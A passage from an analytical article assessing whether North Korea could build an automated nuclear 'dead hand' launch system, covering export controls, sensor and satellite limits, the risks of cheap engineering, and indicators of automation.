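Export controls on chips therefore do little to prevent a dead hand. They can slow drone development and image analysis, but nobody can keep a country that builds intercontinental missiles from obtaining a simple processor, a pressure gauge and some cable. Good sensors are harder to get, and the Russian air-defence systems may matter more here than a shipment of AI chips, because such systems normally come with radars.

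The limits would matter more for a machine that launched on warning, because it would need sensors that can detect missiles in flight. According to Van Diepen, North Korea did not try to launch another reconnaissance satellite between a failed launch in May 2024 and the party congress. Even a working one would not be enough, because reconnaissance satellites photograph places from time to time rather than watching continuously for launches. If Kim wanted automation soon, a crude dead hand would be much easier to build than a system that fired before the enemy's missiles landed.

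Poverty would still affect how well a dead hand worked. Engineers with little money might install ten sensors where they needed a hundred, run them all off one power line, or skip the second cable to headquarters. Each saving would make an ordinary failure more likely to look like an attack. Poverty may therefore prevent North Korea from automating safely, even if it doesn't prevent it from automating. That danger could still dissuade Kim, if his engineers dared to tell him about it.

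The AI torpedo and the manoeuvring missile are weak evidence of how close North Korea is to automated launch, because the skills involved are mostly different. North Korea could automate launch even if its AI programme failed. Better signs would be armed missiles at uncrewed sites, sensors around the leadership's bunkers, and buried cables to launch sites.
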